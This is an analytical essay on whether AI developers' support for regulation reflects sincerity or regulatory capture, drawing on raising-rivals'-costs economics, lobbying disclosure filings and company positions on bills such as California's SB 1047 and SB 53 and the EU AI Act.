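Suppose a rule requires every AI developer to spend $10 million a year on tests and paperwork. A large firm with revenue of $1 billion and profit of $200 million would spend 1% of its revenue to comply. A small firm with revenue of $50 million and profit of $8 million would spend 20%, which would turn its profit into a $2 million loss, so it would close. If the large firm won $30 million of the small firm's sales and kept half of that as profit, its gain *g* would be $15 million and its cost *c* would be $10 million, leaving it $5 million better off. It would need to win $20 million of those sales to break even.

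| Version of the rule | Small firm's yearly profit ($ millions) | Large firm's yearly profit ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 8 | 200 |
| Each firm pays 10 | −2, so it closes | 205 |
| Firms with revenue below 100 are exempt | 8 | 190 |
| Large firm pays for both | 8 | 180 |

Rivals don't have to close for the strategy to work. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, modeled a dominant firm that sets the price and a group of small competitors that follow it. If a rule makes each extra unit costlier for the small firms to produce, they produce less and the price rises. The dominant firm gains if, at its original output, the price rises by more than its own average cost. Their condition implies that

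price rise = *m* / (1 + *ε* / ((1 − *σ*)*ε*ₛ)),

where *m* is the increase in the small firms' cost per extra unit and *σ* is the dominant firm's market share. The other two terms measure responses to a 1% price rise: *ε* is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases, and *ε*ₛ the percentage by which small firms expand their output.

If the dominant firm has a 60% share, *ε* = 0.5 and *ε*ₛ = 2, a rule that adds $1 to the small firms' cost raises the price by about 62 cents. The dominant firm profits if its own average cost rises by less than 62 cents. With a 90% share, the price rises by only 29 cents, because the small firms supply too little of the market to affect the price much. A company that has nearly all the customers therefore gains less from this strategy than one that faces serious competition.

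Salop and Scheffman contrast raising rivals' costs with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive out its rivals. A company can raise rivals' costs without selling at a loss, and a mandatory product standard may shut out rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

### The accusations of 2026

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own and told them to stop asking for favors. He accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel", according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He also objected to any approval process that would replace product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have both argued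 that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead.

Whether a rule protects the leading company depends on what it requires and whom it covers. If a leader is six months ahead of a competitor and both must wait 60 days before building on each new model, the gap stays about the same. If only the leader must wait, the competitor can gain up to two months each time. A fixed ceiling on capability would let the competitor catch up, while a license that newcomers struggle to obtain could make the lead permanent. Amodei's November proposal would make frontier companies wait, so it could help those further behind, unless it also covers them as soon as they get close. But his September essay gave the critics some support, because it said coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may have meant only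 that nobody would lose ground to a rival that kept racing. Even so, an arrangement that protects every leader's position could keep newcomers behind.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, also used the word "cartel". In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to letting a few dominant companies write them. He compared their plans for outside evaluators to the credit-rating system. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission designated three rating firms without publishing criteria for how others could qualify. The firms took payment from the companies whose bonds they graded, and later gave top ratings to subprime mortgage securities. This is a good argument for published entry criteria and for evaluators whose income doesn't depend on the companies they examine, but a weaker one against outside evaluation.

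Gomez has commercial interests too. Cohere sells AI that customers can run on their own systems, and *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (Nolan, 2026) reported his warning against dependence on foreign suppliers. In the Axios interview *Good regulation will make for better business* (2023), he welcomed governments' early interest in AI rules and discussed why companies that sell to businesses need different rules from consumer-facing ones. That distinction suited Cohere, just as a light rule for frontier developers would suit OpenAI. Gomez's commercial interest doesn't refute his argument, but observers should examine that interest as closely as Anthropic's.

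Supporters of open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, worry more specifically about rules that might require developers to monitor users or withdraw a dangerous model. A company that runs its model on its own servers can comply fairly cheaply, but the developer of an open model cannot recall copies that strangers have downloaded. Such a rule would be close to Salop and Scheffman's product standard. Olson adds that most of the best open models come from Chinese startups, and that some US companies use them to save money and avoid depending on frontier developers. Anthropic denies wanting to eliminate open models. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its statement that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", though it does want a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. A crackdown would also protect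 Anthropic's own products from imitation.

Critics also connect the warnings to the stock market. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the two companies were presenting themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed new capital before selling shares to the public. Olson wrote that many expected Anthropic's offering to be the largest ever, raising $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion. A warning that a product is dangerously powerful implies that it is powerful, but it also gives investors reason to expect regulation, delays and perhaps lawsuits, so its net effect on the share price is unclear. The timing is weak evidence of a selfish motive, especially for OpenAI, since Altman ruled out a 2026 listing the same weekend he endorsed pacing.

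### What the companies can say in reply

An exemption for small developers answers part of the charge. In the table above, it turns the large firm's $5 million gain into a $10 million loss. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, has such an exemption. But it doesn't protect a medium-sized competitor just above the threshold, and it may discourage a small one from growing past it. An exemption also doesn't prove that the large companies were generous, because small firms may have won it themselves. Stigler observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the original US oil import quotas, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil input, and the largest only 3.8%. An observer should find out whether the company asked for the exemption or only accepted it.

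Anthropic can also point out that it committed itself first, by promising outside evaluators employee-like access. That removes the suspicion that it wants a burden only for others. Its motives could still be partly selfish, because a company that has already paid to set up a system gains if the law makes its rivals do the same.

The third reply is that Anthropic supported regulation before it led the market. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, and Amodei cites his Senate testimony from July 2023, when OpenAI was the clear leader. This counts against the idea that Anthropic began supporting regulation only once it had a lead to protect. But it was already one of a handful of companies building frontier models, so it could have expected to benefit from barriers to newcomers even then. This reply is weaker for OpenAI,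 because Altman proposed licensing when his own company was ahead.

### Separating the motives

A company may benefit from a rule because the rule weakens its rivals, or for other reasons, such as lower risk and a better reputation. It wants the rule if these benefits together exceed the rule's cost to the company. Its support alone therefore doesn't show which kind of benefit made the difference. To find out, an observer needs cases in which the rule gives the company no advantage over its rivals.

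The first step is to work out which companies the rule binds and what share of revenue it would cost each one. Estimates of compliance costs for existing companies aren't enough because, as Ryan (2012) points out in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, they ignore how a rule affects entry and investment, and so miss the companies that never start. Salop and Scheffman showed that where barriers keep newcomers out, a rule that raises every existing firm's costs equally can still increase the whole industry's profits, at customers' expense. Endorsements from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI therefore don't rule out regulatory capture.

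A more revealing test is whether the company backs a version of the rule that hurts it more than its rivals. The engineer Jake Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, proposed a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. This would be expensive for Anthropic, but Anthropic could refuse to back it because it thinks publishing the weights of powerful models is dangerous, so its refusal would reveal little about its motives. A fair test keeps the safety benefit and changes only who pays. For example, the large firm in the table could offer to pay for the small firm's tests as well as its own. That would cost it $20 million a year and leave its rival in business, so it would make the offer sincerely only if *v* were at least $20 million. Real companies could support fees that rise with revenue, or public testing facilities that the largest developers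 pay for.

Observers should also check whether the company accepts enforcement by people it doesn't choose. In 2026 AI executives asked G7 leaders to share some oversight with them through a common framework for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the offer on condition that governments and civil society took part and the results were enforceable. A company should be able to accept those conditions if it wants safety, but has reason to resist them if it wants control over the standards. Anthropic's choice of METR as an example of an evaluator is open to doubt on this point because, according to Olson, skeptics cite financial and personal ties between the two organizations. Anthropic does better on liability, because Amodei's November position that compliance shouldn't shield companies from lawsuits directly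 contradicts what Sacks accused them of wanting.

Share prices can help once a company is listed. An observer can compare the company's return on the day a bill's prospects change with the return expected from the wider market's movement. Suppose a company worth $400 billion falls 2% further than expected when a bill's chance of passing rises from 30% to 50%. That extra loss of $8 billion for a 20-point change implies that investors expect the law to cost the company about $40 billion. If the company's shares had risen while those of its smaller competitors fell, that would suggest that *g* was greater than *c*. Other news on the same day can easily distort the result.

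Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares when they called for pacing in September. The dip in global markets the following Monday probably reflected general fears about AI spending and doesn't show which developers would gain. Olson reported that Gavin Baker, a technology investor, called Amodei surely sincere but said the proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". Joe Lonsdale, who has invested in Anthropic, warned that the company's approach to regulation could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). His criticism deserves some extra weight because an investor in Anthropic would profit from that outcome, although he also co-founded Palantir, a software company with its own interest in AI policy.

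### Selfish support for a good rule

A company that would profit from a rule, like the last company in the $20 million gift example, really wants it. Its support may last longer than that of a company whose chief executive is worried, since the executive could leave. But it will last only while the rule remains profitable. Yandle noted that new technology can leave companies held back by rules that once protected them. An AI developer that falls behind might turn against a testing law it welcomed when it was ahead.

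A company's benefit from a rule doesn't determine whether the rule is good. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes how the economist Sam Peltzman softened Stigler's claim. US drug regulation requires companies to prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which large firms can afford far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to exit. A rule can protect both the public and established companies, and a legislature has to weigh one effect against the other.

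If the $10 million testing rule prevented $100 million of harm a year, the large firm's $5 million gain would be a poor reason to reject it. The legislature could instead look for a version that removed the gain. Exempting the small firm would do that, but it would leave the firm's models untested, and a small developer can build a dangerous one. If the large firm had to pay for both sets of tests, its competitor would stay in business and every model would still be tested.

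## What lobbying disclosures show and leave out

A company that wants Congress to pass or block a bill usually pays people to talk to legislators about it. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, companies that do enough of this must report it every quarter on a form called the LD-2, which anyone can read online. An LD-2 deserves more trust than a press release because a company that knowingly breaks the rules risks a civil fine of up to $200,000. But the form covers only part of a company's lobbying, and it omits whether the company was for or against each bill, which is what an observer most wants to know.

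### One report, field by field

A company must register once it employs a lobbyist and spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. The *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), from the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House, defines a lobbyist as someone paid to lobby who contacts covered officials more than once and spends at least 20% of their time for a client on lobbying over any three-month period. Preparing for a contact counts toward the 20%. Covered officials include members of Congress, their staff, the president and senior political appointees. An outside lobbying firm must register for any client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter. Inside Political Law (2025) notes that these dollar thresholds are low and the test for being a lobbyist is relatively hard to meet, so the 20% rule usually determines who has to register.

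Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June, signed on July 20, is a fairly detailed example of a lobbying disclosure. The dollar figure below comes from *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026).

| Field | Anthropic's entry | What a reader still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Expenses | $1.97 million | How much went to any one bill |
| Issue codes | Seven: computers, science, defense, health, consumer safety, energy, labor | How it divided its effort among them |
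| Specific issues | 12 numbered bills, the annual defense bill, the federal budget, an export rule and some broad phrases | What it wanted changed |
| Houses and agencies | House, Senate, White House Office, Commerce, Treasury | Which officials it met, and when |
| Lobbyists | Seven employees, two of whom worked on consumer safety | Which outside firms it hired |

The entries for computers and science are identical, so the seven codes provide less detail than they seem to. Comparing quarters can reveal more. Anthropic's first-quarter report listed contacts only with Congress and the White House Office. Its second-quarter report added the Commerce Department, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Commerce had imposed export controls on the company in June. Some of the extra lobbying was therefore probably about Anthropic's own products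 rather than AI safety law.

OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 is much vaguer. OpenAI spent $890,000, listed four lobbyists and named no bill. Its longest description of its lobbying topics was "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright". Filers must list bill numbers "to the maximum extent practicable", so either OpenAI lobbied on no particular bill or it left the numbers out. In the same quarter, Google lobbied on at least a dozen specific bills about AI and children's online safety, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026).

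A detailed lobbying report can be used to check a company's public claims. If a company says it is working hard to pass a federal bill, the bill's number should appear on its LD-2. If the number is missing quarter after quarter, the company's lobbyists probably haven't worked on the bill. This check doesn't work when a company reports only broad phrases such as "AI legislation", which could refer to any AI bill.

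### Opposite sides, same form

The LD-2 form has no field for whether the filer supports or opposes a bill. In the first quarter of 2026, both Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia listed H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act, which Tom's Hardware describes as giving Congress ultimate control over exports of high-performance AI chips to adversary nations. Anthropic (2026) described its interest as "matters related to export controls and model distillation", and Nvidia (2026) included the bill among "issues related to semiconductor trade policy".

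The two companies probably wanted opposite things. Nvidia sells advanced chips and had publicly criticized an earlier export bill, according to Gizmodo's *Nvidia Is Not Happy With the Gain AI Act, Says As Much*. Amodei said at the World Economic Forum in January that shipping such chips to China "would be a big mistake". But this evidence comes from outside the forms and concerns export controls in general. Anthropic declined to comment when a reporter asked about the bill itself, according to *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China*.

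The same article describes a social media post claiming that Amodei had hired former Biden staffers to push the issue. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, replied "Correct." Anthropic's filing supports part of this claim. It lists the bill, and one of the company's new lobbyists had worked in the White House until January 2025. But the filing doesn't show why Anthropic hired that person or what its lobbyists asked for.

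### What the totals can show

The table gives the amounts companies reported in their filings, in millions of dollars. Anthropic's figures come mostly from the filings themselves. Most of the others come from Axios, including its *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), and from the campaign group Tech Oversight.

| Quarter | OpenAI | Anthropic | Nvidia | Microsoft | Google | Meta |
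|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 0.92 | 1.01 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Q4 2025 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 6.5 |
| Q1 2026 | 1.02 | 1.56 | 1.29 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 7.1 |
| Q2 2026 | 1.20 | 1.97 | 1.25 | 2.69 | 3.57 | 5.99 |

Google's first-quarter figure for 2026 is an estimate, calculated by subtracting its second-quarter spending from the half-year total in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. According to the same article, OpenAI spent $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, nearly double the year before, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, nearly triple. Both started from a low base, with OpenAI spending $430,000 and Anthropic $220,000 in the third quarter of 2024 (Axios, 2024). Spending linked to xAI is harder to trace. Tech Oversight lists $190,000 for X, Elon Musk's social network, in the first quarter of 2026, but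 xAI's owner, SpaceX, also lobbies.

*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million that quarter, 23% more than in the second. That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but the three companies' figures in the table add up to $4.4 million. The group probably also counted reports from outside firms the companies hired. Its growth rate may still be right, but comparing its $7.5 million with the table's $4.4 million would give a rise of 70% instead.

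Payments to outside lobbying firms are easy to count twice because a company includes them in its own total and each firm also reports them as income. This may be why Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* puts Anthropic's spending at $1.18 million and $1.1 million for the last two quarters of 2025, while the filings collected by LegiList show $1.01 million and $840,000. Companies can also choose which definition of lobbying to use. Anthropic used the disclosure law's definition in early 2026, whereas Nvidia used one from the tax code that also covers state lobbying and appeals to the public.

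These sums are tiny for the companies involved. OpenAI's own reports for 2025 total about $3 million. Asianet Newsable, citing the Financial Times, put the company's expenses that year at $34 billion, so lobbying took less than one cent of every $100 it spent. Meta's $12.3 million for the second half of 2025 was about one cent for every $100 of its revenue. A company can afford this whether or not it is sincere, so the spending is not a costly signal.

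A rise in spending also doesn't show whether a company is lobbying for or against regulation. Suppose Congress takes up a strict testing bill, and 80% of the companies that want it and 80% of those that fear it hire more lobbyists. Higher spending is then equally likely from either group (a likelihood ratio of 1), so an observer who sees a company's spending double learns only that the company cares about something in Washington. The Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government, describes OpenAI's $1.02 million in early 2026 as spending "to stymie regulation". OpenAI may have used the money that way, but the amount isn't evidence that it did. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, drew a similar unsupported conclusion when he told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The same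 article noted that some of the companies favor more oversight.

Total spending is also a poor guide to lobbying success. Nvidia's lobbying spending fell by about a quarter in the last three months of 2025. During those months, Congress left the GAIN AI Act, the export bill Nvidia had criticized, out of the annual defense bill.

### Registers that ask for a position

Other governments' registers have some of the same gaps. The European Parliament, Council and Commission share a Transparency Register, in which companies give their yearly lobbying costs as a range and list the laws they try to influence, but don't have to state whether they support each one. However, an organization generally has to register before it can meet a European commissioner, and commissioners publish lists of their meetings.

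Companies that employ lobbyists in California report each quarter what they paid and which bills they lobbied on, but not whether they supported or opposed them. When legislative committee staff analyze a bill, they normally list the organizations that have formally supported or opposed it. For a bill like SB 53, these lists are more useful than the lobbying register. New York's lobbying reports have traditionally covered the bills and the officials a lobbyist contacted, but not whether the client supported or opposed the bills.

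Colorado requires lobbyists to disclose whether each client supports a bill, opposes it, wants to amend it or is only monitoring it. While the legislature is in session, they must report a new position within 72 hours. Anyone can look up SB 24-205, the state's 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems, and compare a client's recorded position with its public statements. Iowa and Massachusetts also collect lobbyists' positions on bills.

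A company can still obscure its position by reporting a mild category. "Amend" could mean correcting a date or removing every penalty, and a company that says it is "monitoring" a bill may be leaving the opposition to its trade association. An entry of "support" or "oppose" is much more informative, because the company has committed itself in writing on a known date. If a company praised a bill in public while its lobbyist recorded opposition, that would be strong evidence that the praise was insincere.

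### Lobbying that no register records

The 20% rule leaves out most chief executives. One who works 60 hours a week works 780 hours over 13 weeks, and could spend 150 of them lobbying without counting as a lobbyist. The company should still include the cost in its total, but it doesn't have to name the executive. Nvidia's report for early 2026 lists five lobbyists, not including its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Yet a NOTUS photograph shows Huang arriving to talk with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) appeared the same day.

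The most powerful executives can also deal directly with the president. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an accord on the safety of frontier models that leading AI executives signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. An LD-2 might show that a company contacted the White House that quarter, but not what its chief executive asked Trump to add or remove. The Revolving Door Project reports that OpenAI also worked with the White House on an executive order that Trump signed on June 2. Axios listed copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy among OpenAI's lobbying topics for that quarter, but a reader would be unlikely to learn of OpenAI's work on the order from those topics.

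Trade associations let a company pay for lobbying it would rather not do under its own name. An association has to identify a member on its filings only if the member contributes more than $5,000 a quarter to the lobbying and helps to plan or direct it. A member that just pays dues and attends general meetings doesn't have to be listed. Nvidia's published list of its memberships includes TechNet and the Information Technology Industry Council. The council spent $2.88 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to the Revolving Door Project, but outsiders can't tell how much of that served Nvidia.

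An association may also oppose a bill that one of its members supports. The member may still be sincere, since it may have joined for other reasons and failed to change the association's position. An observer can check whether the member told legislators that the association didn't speak for it on that bill. Apple went further in 2009 and left the US Chamber of Commerce over the Chamber's opposition to limits on greenhouse gases. A company that endorses a bill in public but never tells legislators it disagrees with its association gets credit for the endorsement while its dues help pay for lobbying against the bill.

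When a coalition's name doesn't show who pays for it, campaign records can help. For example, a California filing that OpenAI (2026) certified in January identifies the company as a sponsor of the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition.

Paid research is harder to classify. Under the federal guidance, research counts as lobbying if it is meant, at the time it is prepared, to support contacts with officials. A company should therefore report the cost of a study it commissions from a professor to give to senators, but it probably doesn't have to report funding for the professor's general work on regulation, even if a senator later reads the result. Grants to think tanks raise the same problem. An observer can look for company funding in a paper's acknowledgments or a think tank's donor list, but a funded author may sincerely hold views that the company likes.

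Former officials can also give advice without registering as lobbyists. A retired senator might tell a company which legislators are wavering, what worries them and who should call them. If the senator makes no more than one contact, the company doesn't have to list the senator as a lobbyist. Disclosures about registered lobbyists can also be incomplete. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog, found that 22% of quarterly reports listed lobbyists who hadn't fully disclosed their relevant federal jobs.

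The audits can't show how much lobbying goes unreported. Roll Call's *GAO Report on Lobbying* (2014) pointed out that the GAO's mandate didn't require it to find out. Sarah Bryner of OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, told Roll Call (2022) that the audits check compliance with the rules, not whether lobbyists disclose everything the public would consider lobbying. For example, the disclosure law doesn't cover campaigns that urge voters to call Congress.

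### Records requests, leaks and unnamed sources

The best evidence of private lobbying is usually a document the company wrote. Journalists can request letters and emails from US federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, and the EU and many US states have similar laws. *Time* magazine used such a request to obtain a paper on the EU's AI Act that OpenAI sent to EU officials in September 2022, and reported on it in June 2023. A company's proposed wording shows what it wanted far more precisely than any lobbying register. But requests can take months, agencies often black out passages, and the federal law doesn't cover Congress, where much of the lobbying happens. Journalists also tend to request papers about companies they already suspect, so a company with no embarrassing documents on the public record may have attracted less attention.

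Leaks can reveal documents that records requests can't, but the leaker chooses what to release. An email in which a company's lobbyist asks for a weaker penalty looks less damaging if the company also asked for broader coverage. Observers should look for the rest of the exchange and give the company a chance to supply it.

The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* describes an analysis of 100 news stories from 2023 to 2025. Researchers found 249 cases that fit known patterns of corporate capture, including lobbying and the hiring of former policymakers. The study is evidence that AI companies use these methods, but it can't show how often, because journalists write about the cases they discover and find interesting.

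Anonymous reports are weaker still. In November 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) cited four unnamed sources who said that White House officials were pressing lawmakers to keep export limits on AI chips out of the defense bill. Two weeks later, the GAIN AI Act, which contained such limits, was missing from the bill. That makes the report somewhat more believable, but the act had powerful opponents and might have failed anyway. The report also concerned what the White House wanted, so it shows that Nvidia stood to benefit but not what Nvidia asked for in private.

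Suppose an observer thinks there is a 25% chance that a company is secretly fighting a bill it publicly supports, and a newspaper then quotes unnamed officials who say it is. If such a story would appear about 30% of companies that do this and 10% of companies that don't, perhaps because a rival spread a rumor or an aide misunderstood a request for amendments, the likelihood ratio is 3 and the probability rises to 50%. If four sources all heard the claim from the same aide, they should count as one source. Now suppose a records request, rather than a news story, produces the company's own draft of an amendment that would gut the bill. If that would happen with 20% of secret opponents and only 0.5% of other companies, the ratio is 40 and the probability rises from 25% to about 93%.

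The observer learns much less from the absence of a story. With the same figures, there would be no anonymous report about 70% of secret opponents and 90% of other companies, so the probability that the company is a secret opponent would fall only from 25% to about 21%.

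## What companies did when specific bills came up

Once a bill has a text and a date for a vote, an observer can compare a company's earlier statements with its choice to back the bill, oppose it, ask for changes or stay silent. An endorsement is more credible if it comes while legislators could still reject the bill, because it makes the company more likely to have to bear the bill's costs. Praise after the governor has signed the bill carries no such risk, so it is little evidence of support.

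| Measure | What the text required | What companies sought | What changed | When they took positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Strict duties for "high-risk" AI | OpenAI, Google: no automatic high-risk label for general-purpose models. Meta: exemptions for open models | General-purpose models got separate, lighter duties | 2022–23, before the outcome |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | A voluntary way to comply with the Act | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed; xAI signed one chapter; Meta refused | — | After the Act became law |
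| California SB 1047, 2024 | Safety plans, audits, ability to shut models down | Anthropic: fewer penalties before harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta: opposed. Musk: supported | Legislators softened it; the governor vetoed it | Before the outcome |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Published safety plans, incident reports | Anthropic: endorsed. OpenAI: let federal or EU compliance count | Legislators dropped audits; the governor signed it | Anthropic before the final vote; Meta's praise after it |
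| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Safety plans, incident reports, a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Trade groups: veto | The final version dropped the ban and cut fines | OpenAI and Anthropic praised it after the governor signed |
| Federal moratorium, 2025 | Ten-year halt to state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta: backed preemption. Anthropic: opposed | The Senate removed it, 99–1 | Before the outcome |
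| Illinois SB 3444, 2026 | Protection from liability for some AI catastrophes | OpenAI: supported. Anthropic: opposed | — | While the bill was pending |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Licensed evaluators, emergency orders, preemption | Anthropic: circulated a draft of its own. OpenAI: published a blueprint before the bill | Now with House committees | Before the outcome |

### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

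The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, with the heaviest duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. Legislators then had to decide whether to treat general-purpose models, which customers can use for almost anything, as high-risk in themselves or only when somebody built them into a high-risk product.

In the September 2022 paper that *Time* obtained, OpenAI argued that its GPT-3 model was not itself high-risk, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. It also objected to an amendment that could have classed systems as high-risk for producing text or images that people might mistake for human work. Eight months later, Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license AI.

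The two positions are compatible. Altman wanted licenses for models above some level of capability, and GPT-3 could have been well below it. OpenAI's argument also had some technical merit, because only the business that deploys a model knows whether it will write poems or screen job applicants. But that business usually can't inspect the model's training or fix its faults, so a law that puts every duty on the deployer exempts the developer, which is best placed to prevent some harms.

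Other developers asked for similar things. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, Google argued that rules should apply further down the chain from developer to user, and Meta wanted exemptions for open-source systems. The companies avoided the high-risk label, but the final Act gave developers of general-purpose models separate duties, including documentation for most models and safety testing for the most capable. The companies' lobbying may not have been decisive, since France and Germany also pressed for lighter rules.

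OpenAI's conduct was ordinary for a business. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024), in *AI regulation in the European Union*, analyzed 505 responses to a 2020 European Commission consultation. Businesses, like other groups, supported mandatory requirements of some kind, but wanted laxer rules than nonprofits, unions and research institutes did. The gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. Most of the respondents were not AI developers. Still, if businesses typically support regulation while asking for less of it, OpenAI's doing so reveals little about how it differs from them.

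In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that developers could sign to show that they were complying with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Their signatures are weak evidence that they wanted the law, because the Act bound them anyway and signing made compliance more predictable. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Its refusal is stronger evidence of its views because it invited closer scrutiny from regulators, though Meta may have objected more to the code's copyright rules than to its safety rules. xAI treated the two sets of rules differently, signing only the chapter on safety and security.

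### Anthropic's path on SB 1047

California's SB 1047, introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, report incidents and be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules.

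In July, Anthropic registered its position as "Support If Amended" and sent Wiener a list of requested changes. It wanted the state to rely less on penalties before any harm occurred and more on liability afterwards. It also wanted to remove a proposed new agency and narrow several other provisions. Wiener accepted many of the requests in August. The amended bill dropped the agency and largely limited penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger, but kept the audits and the shutdown requirement.

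On August 21, Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". It added that it was not certain of this and still found parts of the bill concerning or ambiguous. The legislature passed the bill about a week later, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Anthropic took its position while it could still have affected the result, but never gave the bill the plain endorsement that "Support If Amended" might have led Wiener to expect.

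The main amendment could have improved the bill or weakened it. In Anthropic's favor, few officials in 2024 knew enough to judge whether a safety plan was adequate, so early penalties might have punished harmless paperwork errors. Liability after a disaster would let companies find their own ways to prevent one. But it is a weak deterrent when the damage could exceed everything a company owns. Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets takes a 1% risk of causing $50 billion in damage. The expected damage is $500 million, but the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its expected liability is only $100 million.

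### What an amendment request can reveal

A company that wants no law at all may still ask for amendments. Suppose a bill would cost the company $100 million and has a 40% chance of passing, for an expected cost of $40 million. An amendment would cut the cost to $30 million but also make the bill less controversial, raising its chance of passing to 60%. The expected cost would fall to $18 million, so the company would ask for the amendment. A sincere company might ask for the same amendment because it thought the original bill was badly written, so the request alone doesn't show whether a company is sincere.

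The sincere and insincere companies' interests diverge once the amendment is in the bill. If the insincere company then opposed the bill and brought its chance of passing back down to 40%, the company's expected cost would fall from $18 million to $12 million. A sincere company would not want to do this. Support after a company gets its amendments is therefore better evidence of sincerity than a promise of support beforehand, but it is not proof, because the insincere company would keep its word if the goodwill were worth more than $6 million.

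Anthropic passes this test in part. After Wiener had made the changes, it could have fallen silent or found new reasons to object, but it wrote a cautiously favorable letter. Several other kinds of evidence would help to distinguish an improvement from a weakening:

- The company asks for some changes that would increase its own duties. Most of Anthropic's requests on SB 1047 removed duties, penalties or officials, which favors the less flattering reading.
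- People who want the bill's goal and have no money at stake think the amended version would work at least as well.
- Private letters and drafts give the same reasons as the public ones.
- The company offers a replacement for whatever it wants to remove. "Delete the audit" is a weakening, while "let a public agency do the audit" may not be.
- The company supports a later bill that avoids its original objections.

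Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's AI disclosure law, on September 8, 2025, days before the final vote and three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it. The law also penalizes false statements. Anthropic was the first major developer to endorse the bill, and its support was clearer than in its letter on SB 1047. But SB 53 was a much lighter bill, and legislators had removed its audit requirement about a week before the endorsement. There is no sign that Anthropic asked for that change. The endorsement shows that Anthropic wanted a transparency law, but not that it would have backed SB 53 with the audit requirement included.

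Anthropic was less favorable to New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. In June 2025, co-founder Jack Clark criticized the bill as too broad and said its fines could hurt smaller companies. One of the bill's sponsors replied that it applied only to large ones. Clark's objection about smaller companies was easier to check than a general complaint about innovation, because the bill's text defined which companies it covered.

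### OpenAI and the states

On the same day that Anthropic wrote to Newsom, OpenAI sent Wiener a letter opposing SB 1047, arguing that Congress, not California, should regulate the most advanced models and that the bill could drive talent out of the state. Google registered its position as "Oppose Unless Amended", and Meta registered "Concerns". Five days after OpenAI's letter, Musk wrote that California "should probably pass" the bill. It would have burdened his own company, xAI, which was building models large enough to be covered, but it would also have bound OpenAI, which he was suing.

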